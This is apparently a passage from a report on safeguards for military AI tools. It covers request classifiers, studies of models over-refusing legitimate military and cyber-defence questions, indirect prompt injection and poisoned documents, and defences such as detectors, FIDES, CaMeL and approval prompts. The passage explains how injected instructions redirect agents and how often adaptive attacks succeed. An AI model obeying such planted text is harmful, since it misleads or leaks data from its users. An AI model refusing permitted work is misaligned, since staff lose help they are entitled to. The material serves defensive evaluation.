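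*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the design that needs only 3.5% of the computing used by the previous generation of classifiers. A very small classifier, called a probe, screens all traffic using signals that the main model already computes. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. Over a month of live traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk weakness, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

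These results are strong, but they have limits. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the new architecture explains little of the fall. The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including any that really were harmful. The one weakness found in 198,000 attempts is a count of attack methods, not of requests that got through, so it isn't a miss rate. Anthropic also tested its own product, on consumer traffic, against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A military school that teaches defence against chemical weapons would send it very different questions.

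An organisation that wants to run its own filter can use an open model such as Meta's Llama Guard. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless requests, or 1.83%. Two rival filters rejected almost none, but they also stopped fewer attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports much higher rates. With a mid-sized guard model in place, 26 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered, as did 35% of a sample from OR-Bench, a test set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. *HE-Guardrail* also used OR-Bench prompts and reports a rate of 2.2%. Part of the gap arises because the higher figures include refusals by the protected model, which turned down 8 of the 100 prompts even without a filter. The papers may also have used different filters and different samples of prompts. A buyer therefore can't infer how often a filter rejects harmless requests from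 a brochure that says only "tested on OR-Bench".

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series, blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) suggests that a small classifier tuned to its task can keep both kinds of error low. In its developers' tests, the classifier missed 6 of 397 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless requests, while an untuned baseline wrongly flagged 85. With so few harmless requests tested, the true false-alarm rate could be several times higher.

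Checks on what users type are usually fast enough to use. *COGNIT-Guard* took about 22 milliseconds per request, and *RealGuard* (2026) reports times of roughly 29 to 68 milliseconds for classifiers with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The classifier should check the request by itself, before the system adds retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding five documents changed the verdict in around 14% of cases for harmless requests and a similar share for harmful ones. Harmless documents tended to shift verdicts towards "safe", which can hide a harmful request. Documents need a separate check because they can contain injected instructions. A force that works in several languages should also test the filter in each of them. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked attempts in English to extract private data but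 allowed 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

### What the alerts do to reviewers

Suppose staff send a tool 10,000 requests a day, 5 of which are hazardous, and a classifier misses 5% of hazardous requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 4.75 hazardous requests and about 100 harmless ones, so a reviewer gets about 105 alerts, of which about 5 are for hazardous requests.

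Reviewing these alerts at five minutes each takes almost nine hours. Worse, the reviewer learns that dismissing an alert is right about 21 times in 22, and after closing sixty false alerts in a day will not read the next one with much care. The classifier alone still misses 5% of hazardous requests, but the classifier and reviewer together could miss far more. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the classifier lets through only one hazardous request every four days, and catching it would give the reviewer more alerts to check.

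The table keeps the same 5 hazardous requests and 5% miss rate and replaces the 1% with measured rates.

| Share of harmless requests flagged | Where the rate comes from | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues, all flags on live traffic | 5 | 49% |
| 0.38% | Sharma and colleagues, extra refusals on live traffic | 38 | 11% |
| 1% | The worked example | 100 | 4.5% |
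| 1.83% | *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard | 183 | 2.5% |
| 26% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, guard model plus the model's own refusals | 2,600 | 0.2% |

Reviewers can check flagged requests carefully in the top row and perhaps the second. This is the best argument for Anthropic's two-stage design. Its probe would send about 550 of the 10,000 requests to the larger classifier, which uses some computing but no reviewer time, and the system would flag only about 5.

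An organisation can also reduce its reviewers' workload. It can warn users directly about queries with middling scores, since a person who made an honest mistake will usually correct it. It can also group alerts by account, because an insider's plan probably takes more than one request. Eoyang wants tools that detect such patterns as well as single malicious queries, and she asks which queries should be reported immediately to the user's command. With the numbers above, reporting every alert to a commander would include about 100 innocent requests a day.

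### Ordinary military questions that filters block

Filters and models built for the public treat questions about explosives, ambushes or malware as warning signs, but such questions may be routine in the armed forces. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), EdgeRunner AI, which develops language models for the military, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. Outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Among model families now on GenAI.mil, Grok 4 refused 45.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3% and GPT 5.2 95.2%, all in their commercial versions.

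These rates don't show how often staff would meet a refusal in daily work, because EdgeRunner asked for questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The company also has an interest in the result, since it sells the alternative. It has released only a machine-written question set, so outsiders can't judge how ordinary the veterans' questions are. Wording seems to matter a good deal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals fell to 29.2% when other models wrote variations on the same questions.

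*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech project with some US Navy research funding, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. But the team had reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violence, and asking a model to pick the lawful option from a list is a much milder request than asking it how to do something. The team also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a few of the refusals may be formatting errors. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate here, although it was the most willing public model in EdgeRunner's test.

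The most realistic requests come from a cyber-defence competition in which American students protect live networks from professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 of the students' prompts, which had not been selected for being hard to answer. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for requests about strengthening systems against attack and zero for requests about reading logs. The researchers work at Scale AI, which is also an AI vendor, and newer models may behave differently. Still, 12.2% is a better guess at the burden on a working team than either 98% or 1.7%.

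Students who told the model they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat claims of authority as a trick because attackers also make them. This is reasonable, since anyone can type such a claim. The sign-in system provides better evidence of authority, and it can identify members of a cyber-defence team so that a filter applies a different threshold to them.

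### How far to loosen the filters

The Pentagon has pressed its vendors for fewer limits on their models. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI accepted its demand to allow any lawful use and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted but offered ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse requests. Documents reportedly show that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system that refused fewer requests (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*).

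The argument for loosening these checks is that refusals can also do harm. A defender responding to an intrusion loses time rewording a refused question, while the attacker can use a model without restrictions. An AI agent may be unable to reword its request, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could fail silently and leave a system exposed.

Eoyang accepts part of this. She writes that a filter that discourages users from killing people makes no sense in a fighting force, but that removing every filter without a suitable replacement could have severe consequences. Someone who asks for help with ransomware on a military network should set off an alarm, whatever their rank. She also imagines a service member on watch over nuclear weapons who has become convinced, through long conversations with chatbots, that the world may be a simulation. A list of forbidden topics would not catch that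 person. She argues from experience and gives no data on how often filters catch insiders, and there is reason to doubt that vendors' filters would stop a determined one. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the guardrails on four leading chatbots did not prevent federal investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks.

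The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. FitzGerald and colleagues argue for "zero refusals" in military models, but they also write that developers should keep many safety behaviours, such as those against harassment or revealing personal information, and remove only those that keep troops from their mission. The two camps still disagree mostly about which requests a model should refuse, and from which users. For example, a bomb-disposal instructor needs answers about explosives that a recruiter doesn't.

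That favours putting the rules in a separate filter, where the organisation can write its own permitted and restricted topics and vary them by role. But most refusals in EdgeRunner's test came from the models themselves. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute blank replies to outside filters, and most models returned few or none. Loosening the outer filter would therefore leave most refusals in place. Altering the model is possible but can weaken it on other tasks. When FitzGerald and colleagues edited the tendency to refuse out of one of their own models, it answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions instead of 3%, but its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered those scores by 14%.

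A buyer that can't alter the model can still choose between models by testing each one on legitimate questions from its own staff and on requests it wants blocked. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2026) warns that tests and guardrails rarely transfer fully between model versions or vendors, so the buyer will have to repeat the tests when either changes.

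## Checks on the documents and web pages the model reads

A request classifier examines what the user typed, but most of the text that reaches the model in a retrieval system comes from other people. An analyst might type "Summarise this week's statements from their defence ministry", and the software then adds thirty web pages that the ministry wrote. One of those pages could include a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to leave out a certain exercise, and the model might comply. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no account on the tool or access to the network, because the analyst's own software fetches the hostile text. A tool that only writes text may produce a slanted summary, while an agent that can search restricted files and send messages may leak a restricted file.

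A planted document can also mislead without containing any instruction. The UK government's *AI Insights* lists "RAG poisoning", the introduction of malicious data into the sources a model reads, as a separate kind of attack. For example, an adversary might post a false shipping notice where collectors will find it. The model then does what the analyst asked but repeats the false notice. Outdated documents cause similar errors without an attacker.

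Unlike an office that answers questions about travel rules, intelligence staff can't keep strangers' text out of their tool, because they have to read material such as an adversary's newspapers, tenders and social media posts. *AI Insights* warns that attackers put instructions in images and other attachments, hoping that the software that processes those files has weaker defences. A check on plain text alone would miss those instructions.

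### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into a form field, and a badly written site runs it as a command. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command first and pass the user's text separately, so the database cannot interpret that text as an instruction.

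In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that it is dangerous to assume the two problems have the same kind of solution, as security staff often do. A database engine processes commands and data differently, but a language model receives both in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so there is no boundary inside it for developers to enforce. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application, and the model receives that line as text, just as it receives the recruiter's instruction.

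He concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and that an organisation should treat it as a risk that remains after every precaution. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A team should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can operate, and work out the worst result. If the organisation can't tolerate that result, a language model may be wrong for the task.

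In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson from the comparison with SQL injection. They work at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents. They argue that SQL injection declined because developers stopped trying to recognise malicious queries and changed the structure of the system. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so a similar defence for language models has to sit outside the model, between it and its tools.

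David C also recommends safeguards outside the model, so the disagreement is mostly about how much protection the comparison with databases implies. A parameterised query protects the database whatever the user types, whereas software around a language model can protect only the actions it controls and leaves the model's written answers open to manipulation. His warning therefore applies most strongly to summarising and question-answering, which is what most military users do with these tools. It concerns current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data, but a team fielding a tool now can't count on that.

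### Three families of defence on the same tasks

Developers have tried to detect hostile text before the model reads it, to train the model to rank its owner's and user's instructions above anything in a document, and to design the system so that untrusted text can't trigger actions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of defence on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily errands, and combined the tasks with attackers' goals to make 560 attack cases. In every task the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more, and it meets at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page.

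The table gives a selection of their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a model in its own right.

| Defence | Approach | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Detection | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detection | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as data | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
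| Meta SecAlign | Training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Design | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | Design | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Design | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low number in the last column means little if the agent completes almost none of its owner's tasks, because such an agent can't complete an attacker's tasks either. Li and colleagues also used a standard attack that they call relatively weak against the latest models, and they chose older models partly because newer ones have probably been trained on that attack. A determined attacker might do considerably better than these figures suggest.

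### Detecting hostile text

A detector is usually a separate classifier that reads each retrieved document before the main model does. If it finds an apparent injection, the software discards the document or cuts out the suspicious passage. The simplest detectors block known phrases. David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

PIGuard did badly in the table because it also flagged the helpful instructions. This should worry a military buyer, because regulations, orders and maintenance checklists consist largely of instructions. A detector that works well on news articles could reject much of a unit's own library, so the team needs to test it on that library first.

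PromptGuard2 let ordinary work through, but when it detected an attack, the software discarded everything the agent's tool had returned, including facts the task needed. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes the hostile passage and keeps the rest. Its developers tested it on questions about documents, against an attacker who knew how the filter worked. The model answered 85% of questions correctly, and attacks succeeded in about 5% of cases. With longer documents, accuracy fell to 65% and attacks succeeded in 23% of cases. On the shorter documents, fewer attacks succeeded against two rival defences, but the model answered only 6% and 10% of questions correctly because those defences discarded the material it needed. An attack success rate is therefore uninformative unless the vendor also reports how much useful work the model could still do.

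Detectors have a poor record against people who study them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a study in which attacks adapted to the defence got past all eight published defences more than half the time. A later study, which Narisetty and colleagues recount, took twelve defences, most with reported attack success near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The twelve included trained models as well as detectors. (How to run such tests is a subject for the section on measuring what a guardrail stops.)

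A detector can still catch careless attacks and flag suspicious documents for a person to review. The reviewer then has to work out why each document was flagged. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inject Detection with Generative Explanation as an Investigative Tool*, trained small models at Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency to write a reason for each verdict. Three evaluators found the explanations generally acceptable, but they read only ten samples. The models also judged users' prompts, so it is not yet clear whether the approach works for documents.

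### Training the model to rank instructions

In this approach the developer shows the model many examples in which a document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and trains it to prefer answers that follow the user. Spotlighting, a related method, needs no training. The software puts markers around retrieved text to help the model treat it as data.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance in the table, completing about as many tasks as undefended GPT-4o while letting through 9% of attacks. It is unclear how much of this came from the security training. Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Meta built SecAlign, let through 11.9% of attacks but completed only 6% of tasks under attack, so attacks may have failed as much because it couldn't carry them out as because it resisted them. On AgentDojo, an older and easier set of tasks, SecAlign let through only 1.9% of attacks.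 However, Narisetty and colleagues report that attackers who adapted to SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time.

Repeated attacks can succeed even when a single attempt usually fails. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, against attackers who adapted their attempts in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been above 99%, so some scenarios probably resisted attack much better than others. An adversary that publishes hundreds of pages a week can easily make a hundred attempts.

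Defenders can watch for signs of a long attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the strongest defences that relied on the model withstood 247 to 277 rounds of attack through the chat box before they failed. David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because repeated failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an approach. But an attacker who can buy access to the same commercial model can practise on it elsewhere, and the defender's logs will then show only the finished attempt.

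### Designing the system so that text cannot trigger actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some injections will fool the model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. Security then depends on ordinary software that restricts the agent, which an attacker can't manipulate with prompts.

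The simplest application is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the tools and files its task requires. David C passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading a foreign ministry's website should therefore have no more authority than the ministry. It may write a summary, but it shouldn't be able to search classified files or send email in the same session.

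Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents that need to do more. In one, the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a named manager, a hostile calendar entry can't add a second recipient, though it can still change the body of the message. In another pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An analyst could use this to sort 500 trade notices by whether they mention a certain port. A planted notice could cause a wrong answer about itself but couldn't affect how the system sorts the other 499.

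A third pattern splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this arrangement formally. An injection can't add an action to the plan, but the quarantined model can still copy private notes into a reply that was already part of the plan. The designer can prevent this by tagging data with its origin and checking the tags before any data leaves the system. Private data can still leak if the agent takes different steps depending on that data, because the steps reveal something about it.

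### How FIDES tracks what the agent has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that combines separated models with tags of this kind. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered it, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes on the restrictions of every source, so one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text drawn from both.

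Suppose an analyst asks the agent to summarise three foreign news articles and send the summary to the watch officer.

1. The agent fetches the articles. The software labels them untrusted, stores them out of sight and gives the planning model only a name for each, as if handing over sealed envelopes.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents. The software puts the summary in another sealed envelope, which is also untrusted.
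3. The planning model requests a message to the watch officer with that envelope as its text.
4. Ordinary software checks the labels. The decision to send and the address both came from the analyst's request, so it lets the message go, although the summary inside is untrusted.

The planning model can also open an envelope and read the articles itself. The software then treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. If a task depends on the contents, the planning model can instead have the quarantined model return a single yes or no, which leaves little room for an attack.

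Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 simulated office tasks. By their count, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks and FIDES carried out none. With the envelopes but without the final check, 21 attacks succeeded, so the check is essential. They did not count attacks that changed only the wording of a text without changing the agent's steps or leaking data. That exclusion makes sense for an agent that pays invoices, but in intelligence work an attacker may only want to put a false paragraph in a summary.

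The protection costs a good deal of useful work, as the share of tasks completed with no attack under way shows.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

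Average completion across the four kinds of task fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues found that most failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. A better model recovers part of the loss. When they replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

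CaMeL, a similar design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, performs very differently depending on the task. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. But it completed none of Li and colleagues' tasks. CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, and by Li and colleagues' count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, whereas all of theirs do. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed the fallback that such designs depend on. Most staff work probably falls between these extremes, so a buyer should count how many of its own tasks an agent could plan before opening any documents.

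Few studies have tested these designs against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues did so for Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules and can be added to an existing agent. With a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. They caution that they tried only one hand-made attack on one weak model, and the work has not been peer-reviewed. The result is encouraging, but these designs have been tested far less than detectors have.

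Better engineering may reduce the loss of useful work without eliminating it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that rearranging how agents communicate recovers lost work only up to a point. *Twin Agent* (2026) instead describes a design that gives up the formal guarantee. One agent reads the untrusted material and passes short hints, whose size the owner can limit, to another agent that acts. The developers report far fewer successful attacks with much of the useful work intact, but they accept that a stronger attack might defeat the design.

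### Approval for consequential steps

When the software can't determine whether an action is safe, it can request a person's approval. Many commercial agents do this before every consequential action, and people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, therefore counts the approvals each design requires. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that requested approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks without any approval, and FIDES finished 50%. A new version, in which the planning model takes the security rules into account, finished 59%.

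FIDES does at least a third less useful work than an agent that acts freely, but it does more by itself than one that stops for permission at every step, and it leaves its supervisor fewer prompts to read. No people took part in the test. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so their numbers measure how often the software asks for approval, not how well people would judge its requests.

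The new version can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email listing ten jobs needs one approval rather than ten. But a user who overlooks a harmful instruction in the document has then authorised it. This may be reasonable for a colleague's email, but a defence team should disable the option for anything an adversary could have written.

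For an agent that reads outside material, the team could require approval before it sends anything beyond the unit, changes a record or opens a restricted file. The approval screen should show the exact action and where its contents came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels because an attacker can't alter them, whereas the model's description of the action may reflect the injection.

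### Documents that are false without being hostile

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* describes querying and summarising documents as a lower-stakes use that suits an army, and expresses doubt that models will be secure enough for planning operations. Limiting what a model may do is sensible, but the stakes of a summary depend on who acts on it. The report on the Chinese ship's cargo, for example, was only text, but it nearly led to a boarding.

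None of the defences described so far checks whether a document is accurate or current. If the contracting officer's cancelled regulation is still in the collection, an injection filter passes it because it contains no hostile instruction. A model trained to rank instructions has no conflict to resolve. FIDES would probably label the regulation trusted, because the integrity label depends on who could have written a text and no outsider could have altered this one. The officer would still get the old rule.

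The filter also lets through a sincere mistake in a foreign newspaper or a falsehood planted in plain prose, because neither contains anything it can detect. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that controls on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. A vendor could truthfully report that its product stopped every injection in a test, even if the tool repeated every false statement in the collection.

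### Vetting the collection

Protection against false and outdated documents has to begin with controlling what enters the collection. Rules and technical manuals should be in a separate collection from foreign public text, because approval means something different for each. A named owner for regulations can limit sources to the issuing office and restrict who may add or replace files. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for an insider or someone using a stolen account to plant a false version.

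For material that nobody can approve as true, such as an adversary's press releases, the owner can record who published each item and when the team collected it. The tool can then attribute the claim in its answer, as in "the ministry states that the exercise ended on Friday". The analyst also needs to know how many independent origins a claim has. Ten websites that copied one news agency's story are one source, but a search that returns all ten will make the claim look well supported.

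Each official document needs the date it took effect and, where relevant, the date it lapsed. The file date is a poor substitute, because copying a 2019 regulation to a new server may make it look recent. Version control links each document to the one it replaces, so the search can return only the current version by default. The owner should archive old versions instead of deleting them, since a lawyer may need the rule that applied when someone signed a contract three years ago.

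Removing a stale record means removing every copy the tool can reach. The search database holds its own copy of each passage, and the system may also have saved summaries or earlier answers. If the owner replaces only the original file, the tool can keep quoting the cancelled text. After a mistake or an attack, the team can use a log of additions and removals to find when a bad document arrived and which answers drew on it.

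In a collection the size of GAMECHANGER's, with more than 50,000 documents, replacing just 2% a year would mean approving 1,000 new versions, or about four every working day. If an urgent new rule waits a week for approval, the collection will be out of date during that week. The issuing office should therefore be able to mark the old version as withdrawn at once, so that the tool stops presenting it as current while the new one awaits approval.

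## Source citations and explanations of the answer

Even with a well-kept collection, the model can misread the right regulation, and someone then has to notice the error. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reported that GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it provides. How well they can do that depends largely on what the tool shows them besides the answer.

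### Four things that people call explainability

Suppose a contracting officer asks whether she may approve a $9,000 repair without inviting bids, and the tool says yes. It could add a link to a regulation, a written rationale, the reasoning it generated before answering, or a confidence estimate. People call all of these "explainability", but they provide different information and help detect different failures.

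A source link lets an officer check a claim. When she opens it, she may find that the answer misquotes a rule, or cites a cancelled regulation or a poor source. The link is weak evidence of how the model produced the answer, because a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a page that looks relevant.

A written rationale gives reasons why the answer might be right, such as "because the limit for your grade is $15,000". The model generates it like any other text, so it might not describe what led to the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why each of 12 wrong answers was correct, and it wrote a paragraph for every one. Participants in their experiment rated these paragraphs 5.51 out of 7 as justifications, compared with 5.52 for paragraphs supporting correct answers.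 A rationale can still expose an error if it contains a contradiction or a premise the reader knows is false.

Many newer models write out visible reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces its answer partly from this text, so the text is more closely tied to how the answer was produced than a rationale written afterwards. It can reveal that the model misread the question or picked up an instruction from a hostile document, but it can also omit something that influenced the answer.

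A stated confidence, such as "90% sure", doesn't show the sources or reasons behind an answer. It could help a user spot a guess if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), warns that AI often writes the explanations users see, and that these can obscure the true rationale or hide flaws. The warning applies most strongly to written rationales, because a link to a source at least leads to text that the model didn't write.

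### How often a citation supports its claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as distinct failures, and a tool that rarely makes one can still often make the other.

Tools that search the web now rarely invent links. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from those four companies. They found that 1% to 2% of the cited links were hallucinated.

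Real links that don't support the claim are much more common. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models research questions on the web and write cited reports (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). Their software opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the model family that GenAI.mil launched with, reached 48.5%.

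Other measurements vary just as widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested search engines that write answers, along with deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) gave similar agents 100 research tasks.

| Measurement | Systems | Citations that supported their claim |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Search engines that write answers | 40–68% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Deep research agents | 31–79% |
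| *DeepResearch Bench* | Deep research agents and models with search | 78–94% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | 39–77% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 3 open models | 24–51% |

Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from *DeepResearch Bench*, yet the newer models they tested scored far lower. Models are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, so the scoring probably explains much of the gap. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a citation could fail for a sentence it was never meant to support. Their judge also counted uncertain cases as failures, and it read only the first 5,000 characters of a page when assessing relevance. If it did the same when checking facts, it missed any support further down. The true rates may therefore be higher than 39% to 77%, although a human reader would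 also tend to assume that a citation covers the sentences before it.

The effect of longer searches is harder to attribute to scoring. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two calls to its search tools, 79% of its citations supported their claims. The share fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic, so a reader skimming the references would not have noticed the decline. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, listed deep research among the uses of GenAI.mil in his launch email, which Lopez quotes. On this evidence, staff should check citations more closely after a longer search, even though they might reasonably take its length as a sign of more careful work.

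All these tests used public web pages, so they don't show how well a tool cites a private library of regulations. A vendor's general safety scores are unlikely to show this either. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on responsible AI, found that safety benchmarks cover bias and toxicity heavily but provenance only sparsely. A team can measure citation accuracy itself by drawing 100 cited claims from trial answers and having a specialist check whether the cited passage supports each one.

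### The Pentagon's claim about web search

CDAO claimed that Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucination but gave no measurement. Amani and colleagues ran a relevant test, though not with Gemini. They let each model decide whether to search before answering, then switched search off and repeated the prompts that had led to a search. An automated judge scored the factual accuracy of both answers on a scale up to 5.

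| Model | Prompts out of 1,000 that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search made three of the four models more accurate, by about half a point or a little more, and made the fourth slightly less accurate. This is a real benefit, but it cannot be converted into a percentage of hallucinations prevented. The judge's scores were within one point of human raters' scores only 67% to 77% of the time, which is a loose standard for measuring differences smaller than a point, although averaging over many prompts removes some of the noise.

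The second column shows that GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 14% of the prompts, so a platform can offer web search and still give most of its answers without it. That may be sensible, since models' answers scored higher when they did not search, probably because the questions were easier. But a user who has heard that the tool is "web-grounded" may assume that it searches the web for every answer.

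Searching doesn't ensure that every claim is supported either. Amani and colleagues split search-based answers into single claims and checked each against every page the search had returned. They found no support for at least 15% to 20% of the claims. On ChatGPT, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. When a claim does have a source, that source may be weak for military purposes. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, although the models tended to cite sites that were more popular than the average result.

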